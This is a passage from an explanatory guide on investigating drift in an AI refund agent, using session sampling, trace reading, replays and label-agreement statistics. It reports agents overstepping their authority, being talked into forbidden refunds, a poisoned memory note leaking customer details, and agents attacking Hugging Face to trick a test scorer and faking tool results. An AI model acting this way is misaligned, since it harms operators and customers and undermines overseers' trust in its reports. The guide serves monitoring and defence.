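| Changed mind (50 sessions) | 10 | 10 | 40 |
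| All (100 sessions) | 50 | 20 | 80 |

The mix of requests is the same in all three columns, so it cannot explain either shift. Only damaged-goods cases shifted in the cautious week, and only change-of-mind cases shifted in the reckless week.

Next, the shop checks its logs for changes. Suppose that in the cautious week, a new version of the look-up tool went live an hour before the extra escalations began. In the reckless week, the version labels for the model, prompt and tools stayed the same, but the agent had started reading a new stored note in its changed-mind sessions.

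Timing alone doesn't prove that either change was the cause. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI knew exactly what it had changed, but could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together.

### Choosing which sessions to read

If a share *p* of sessions is harmful, the chance that *n* randomly chosen sessions include none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5% are harmful, 59 sessions are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

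| Share of sessions that are harmful | Sessions to read for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

These figures assume a large pool of sessions. In a pool as small as the shop's, slightly fewer are enough.

The shop can read far fewer sessions if it samples from the part that shifted. Suppose the reckless week's 100 sessions include 10 refunds that lost the shop money, all among the 40 changed-mind refunds. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 10, the shop would have to read 25 sessions picked at random from the whole week, but only 10 picked at random from the changed-mind refunds.

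Finding one harmful session gives little information about how common such sessions are. If an operator reads ten sessions from a large group and one is harmful, the true rate could be from 0.3% to 45%, at 95% confidence. An operator that needs the rate, perhaps to estimate its losses, has to read many more sessions.

The comparison group shows which oddities are new. If readers find that the agent misread the customer's message in 4 of 20 changed-mind sessions from the reckless week and in 4 of 20 from the baseline, the misreading is probably not the cause. The shop should also read some damaged-goods sessions from the reckless week, because any cause that affected the whole agent should appear there too.

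Reviewing 59 sessions at five minutes each takes about five hours. Reviewers will probably spend most of that time on harmless activity, as Snowflake's did. The review will take longer if the records are scattered. Most respondents to the Salt Labs survey expected to need hours or days to reconstruct what a single agent did the previous day.

### Reading beyond the outcome

Checking only how each session ended would save an investigator time but miss much of what matters. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* describes a pair of runs in which two agents received the same request to email a summary of a quarterly financial report. Both sent the summary, but one also read confidential board minutes and included the next quarter's budget plans in the email. The paper calls the two results identical from the user's point of view. That is hard to accept given the extra content, but a check that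 a summary had been sent would have passed both runs.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) show in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* how much outcome measures can miss in customer service. They read the records of 13 models on τ-bench's airline tasks, the source of the customer-service tests described earlier. They measured success as the share of tasks that an agent completes in all five attempts.

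The team found from the records that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Excluding these tasks raised average success from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies a success rate of only 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Some rise was inevitable because the team began its search with tasks that almost every agent had failed. Still, anyone who had seen only the scores would have blamed the agents for faults in the test.

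The team also looked for conversations in which a customer talked the agent into a credit, refund or upgrade that the policy forbade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar success rates, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The comparison covers only 13 tasks, a language model did the labelling, and both models are now old. Still, it shows that success rates can miss a weakness that would cost a shop money.

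Whoever reads the traces at the refund shop therefore needs the whole session, including what the customer asked, what the look-up returned and what the agent was allowed to do. Suppose the traces show the following.

| | Cautious week, damaged goods | Reckless week, changed mind |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in question | 40 escalations | 40 refunds |
| What the look-up returned | No photograph in 30 sessions, although the customer had sent one | "Goods not yet returned" in 22 sessions |
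| What the agent did | Escalated because it could not confirm the damage | Paid before the goods came back |
| Classification of those sessions | Fault outside the agent | Unsafe conduct |

In the cautious week, the agent escalated claims because the new look-up tool had stopped passing on photographs, which left it without evidence for them. Escalating them was correct and did not mean that the agent had become more cautious. If it had escalated the same claims with the photographs available, "excess caution" would have been the right label.

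The reckless week also included some legitimate adaptation. The goods had already arrived in 18 of the 40 refunds, compared with 10 in the baseline, so eight more customers got a correct refund without waiting for staff. The shop has to label sessions one by one, because a single label for the week would hide this improvement.

Ezell and colleagues offer a way to go from the label to the cause. They adapt methods from fields such as aviation, in which an accident is the end of a chain, and group an agent's contributing factors under three headings:

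- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing prompt and the software around the model. In the shop, that software lets a note about one customer reach every session.
- **Contextual factors** come from the task, the tools and the available information. Here the factor is the note itself, in which a member of staff had written "goods on their way back, refund at once" about one trusted customer.
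- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act. The agent applied an instruction about one customer to all of them, which is a failure of understanding.

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe faults in an agent's outputs, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person. The scheme is useful in practice because each heading suggests a different repair. The shop could restrict each note to the customer it concerns, delete this note, or block change-of-mind refunds until the goods arrive.

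### Hindsight

In 12 of the 22 early refunds, the parcel turned up a few days later. In the other 10, the customer kept both the goods and the money. A reader who knows this will tend to judge those 10 refunds more harshly, although the agent had the same information and did the same thing in all 22.

The shop can limit hindsight by cutting each trace off just before the payment and asking the reader what the agent should do next. It can also mix in baseline sessions without saying which are which. Researchers use similar precautions. Kirgis and colleagues hid the benchmark's grade for each attempt from their model judges, and *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* hid from its judges which model they were assessing.

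### Agreeing on the labels

Readers may not agree about why an agent did something. The three model judges in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* studied 600 runs in which an agent had exceeded its authority. For the reasons behind the failures, Fleiss' kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement mentioned earlier, was only 0.085. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each session, find the share of pairs of judges who chose the same label. With three judges, this is 1 if all agree, 1/3 if two agree and 0 if none do.
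2. Average these shares over all sessions to get the observed agreement, *P*.
3. Square each label's share of all the labels given, and add up the squares. This is the agreement expected by chance, *P*ₑ.
4. Kappa is (*P* − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ), so it is 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

Suppose three of the shop's staff sort 100 sessions into the four classes and use each class equally often. *P*ₑ is then 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If all three agree on 10 sessions, only two agree on 64, and none agree on 26, *P* is (10 + 64/3)/100, or 0.313, and kappa is about 0.08.

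A majority vote would conceal how low this agreement is. It would give 74 of the 100 sessions a label, but staff who picked labels at random would reach a majority on about 62. The judges' consensus in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* also required only two votes out of three, and the paper rightly does not treat the reasons as validated. Kappa can also be low because nearly every session gets the same label, as happened in the same judges' other task, so operators should check the raw agreement too.

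More precise questions usually help. Kirgis and colleagues advise starting with a broad question, reading examples, and narrowing it to conditions that a reader can check. For example, readers may disagree about whether a refund was reckless, but they can check the trace to see whether, before the agent paid, the look-up reported that the goods had arrived.

If a language model does the labelling, people need to check it on sessions that weren't used to write its labelling question. Kirgis and colleagues recommend drawing equal numbers from each class, but this makes it easy to underestimate missed cases. Suppose a model flags 50 of 1,000 sessions. Staff check all 50 and find that 40 are harmful, then check 50 of the other 950 and find one. The model caught 40 of the 41 harmful sessions they found, but one in 50 suggests about 19 harmful sessions among the 950 unflagged ones, so the model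 may have caught only about two thirds of the total.

### Counting near misses

Reading sessions can't prove that an agent is safe. As with the 1% gates described earlier, if 300 sessions contain no incident, the true incident rate could still be close to 1%, at 95% confidence. At the shop's 100 sessions a week, that would be about one incident a week.

Near misses are usually more common than incidents, so they are easier to find in a small sample. The 12 early refunds whose parcels later arrived are near misses. If the shop looks only for losses, it has to read 10 of the 40 changed-mind refunds for a 95% chance of finding one. If it looks for any refund paid before the goods came back, 22 of the 40 qualify and reading 4 is enough.

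The shop should still report the two counts separately, because their ratio can vary. In Voroshilov's simulation, for instance, the agent searched outside the authorised group far more often than it contacted anyone there. Near misses may also rise only because staff have begun to read more carefully.

METR's public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes many such cases. METR is a non-profit that tests the capabilities and risks of AI models. It uses "incident" for any case in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, whether or not harm followed. The catalogue gives each of its 44 incidents a score for overreach and another for deceptiveness. METR (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deceptiveness as the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal what it had done.

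METR sorts each case into one of four tiers on each scale, by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then scores the case within its tier. Twenty-five of the 44 cases involve both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

The two scales would be useful labels for an operator. If the refund agent pays early and records that the goods are still in the post, a routine check of the trace will find the early payment. If it falsely records that the goods have arrived, only a comparison with the warehouse's records will reveal the problem. Overreach is harder to score because the agent must have acted "knowingly", and the refund agent had a note that seemed to authorise early payment.

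The catalogue can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. METR took 18 of the cases from its own tests, choosing those that seemed most interesting. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published reports on its models, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more than other developers. Claude Opus 4.7 helped grade the cases, and seven of those 21 involve its own conduct. METR also reports that no agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that erased the evidence would be less likely to appear in the catalogue.

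### Replaying a session

So far the case against the stored note depends on timing. A replay can test it. *DriftGuard* describes a procedure for agents with memory:

1. Restore the session as it was just before the action in question, including the data in its tools.
2. Let the agent continue with all its stored notes unchanged.
3. Have a language model rewrite one note to remove the suspect instruction while keeping its harmless facts. Let the agent continue again from the same point.
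4. Record four separate results: whether the next action changed, whether a successful attack disappeared, whether a rule violation disappeared, and whether a failed task now succeeded.
5. Repeat the pair of runs three times and keep the majority answer to each question.

In the shop, the agent pays early when the note is intact and waits for the goods when the note no longer says "refund at once". If early payment counts as a violation, the answers to the first and third questions are yes.

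A replay can identify a cause that looks harmless. In an example from *DriftGuard*, an airline-booking agent has two notes, one that automatic measures score as suspicious and one that looks routine. The routine note causes the agent to send the customer's details to an attacker, and only rewriting that note prevents the leak. The suspicious note has no effect.

The shop can investigate the cautious week in the same way, by restoring the missing photographs to the look-up's results and replaying the cases. If the agent then issues the refunds, the tool fault explains the escalations. All these replays need to run on a copy of the shop's systems that cannot issue real payments.

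Replays take a lot of compute, since a single action with four notes and three repeats requires 15 continuations of the session. *DriftGuard* therefore trains a model to predict the results without a replay. In one test, about 4% of the notes were causing drift, and the model found 55% of those while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. For every 1,000 notes, that means 23 correct flags and about 96 wrong ones. An operator could use the predictions to decide which notes to replay, but they aren't enough on their own to blame a note.

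Chance can also produce a misleading replay. *DriftGuard* reduces this risk by using the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices, in both runs of a pair. An operator that rents its model may not be able to set the seed. Suppose the refund agent pays early in 30% of runs, whatever the note says. By chance alone, the majority of three pairs would show a changed action 38% of the time. A violation would seem to disappear 11% of the time, since only a change in one direction counts. Twenty runs with the note and twenty without would give stronger evidence.

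Changing one note at a time can miss a note that causes early refunds. If two notes both contain an instruction to refund immediately, the agent will still pay early after the shop rewrites only one. The shop should also try rewriting similar notes together.

### What records can establish about motive

Reading traces can show that the obvious explanation for an agent's behaviour is wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seemed to do this mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

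The evidence was the reasoning the agents had written down as they worked. Many had tasks that could not be completed as intended, and they were looking for a way to trick the scorer into passing them. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that learning about the scorer was the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or shared infrastructure and login details. The agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

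The motive in the records affects the choice of remedy. Removing the impossible tasks would have addressed that motive directly, while hiding the answers better would probably have done little about it. But Ezell and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that produced its actions, so it is imperfect evidence of motive.

METR's account has other limits:

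- **Reading.** The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack.
- **Missing records.** Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity.
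- **Falsified records.** At least 96 transcripts contained tool results that agents had deliberately faked. All the fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.
- **Scope.** The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The Decoder reports that, by METR's own estimate, a full investigation could take weeks or months.

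METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. The shop's sessions are a few steps long and a person can read one in minutes, so reviewing them will cost far less. An operator whose agents work for days at a time will probably need language models to read the transcripts, and a budget for people to check the results.

### Deciding, and improving the score

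The shop responds differently to the two weeks. In the cautious week, it repairs the look-up tool and leaves the agent running. In the reckless week, it deletes the note and tries to recover the money from the 10 customers who kept their goods. It also requires approval for every changed-mind refund until replays confirm the fix. At the earlier figure of £4 in staff time per case, approving 40 refunds a week costs £160, compared with the £330 the shop lost on wrong refunds. In the longer term, it adds a gate that blocks any changed-mind refund until the look-up shows that the goods are back.

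After a repair, the refund shop has to check that the agent still does its job, for example by confirming that customers whose goods have arrived still get their money promptly. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, one Qwen model exceeded its authority in 61% of runs. This fell to 8% when the model ran in software that separates planning from execution. But of the runs in which it stayed within its authority, only 23% completed the task, down from 94%. An operator that counted only violations would have missed this drop.

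The shop can then use the labels to improve the score. The share of changed-mind refunds paid before the goods came back was 0 of 10 in the baseline and 22 of 40 in the reckless week, so it would make a good new component. Unlike the stability index, it also shows whether behaviour got better or worse. The share of damaged-goods look-ups that return no photograph belongs on a separate monitor for the tool. The shop should keep both weeks as labelled test cases for any new weights or thresholds, and leave them out of the next baseline.

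Labels from alarms come only from weeks in which the score was high, so the shop can use them to count false alarms but not to find what the alarm missed. The shop can start to fill this gap by reading ten random sessions in every week without an alarm. If none of the roughly 500 sessions read over a year is harmful, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of all sessions in those weeks were harmful.
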